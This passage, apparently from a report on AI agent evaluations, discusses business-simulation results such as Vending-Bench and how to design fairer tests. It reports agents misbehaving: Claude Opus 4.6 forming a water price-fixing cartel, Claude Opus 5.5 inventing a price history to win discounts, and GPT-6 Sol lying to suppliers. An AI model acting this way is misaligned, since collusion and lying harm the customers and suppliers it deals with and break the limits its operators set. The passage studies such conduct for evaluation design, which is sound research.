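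Models also behave differently depending on how success is defined. In the vending simulation, the agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year matters. Claude Opus 4.6 was careful in the office tasks, but in this simulation it formed a cartel to fix the price of bottled water, according to Futurism. How careful an agent is in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how careful it will be in another.

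The evidence on whether misconduct increases earnings is mixed. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the highest earner, never lied, while Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price history to get discounts and earned $6,000 less. But GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it came second. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned much less. Its honesty may have cost it money, or it may have been worse at business. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same model's income from running the machine with and without permission to bluff.

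The same problem would arise in a test of strange goals. If an agent made fewer spheres than marbles, it might lack the skill, or it might be less willing to break a rule for a purpose that nobody cares about. A simulated workshop should therefore let the agent achieve either goal without breaking rules, and the experimenters should record rule-breaking separately from output.
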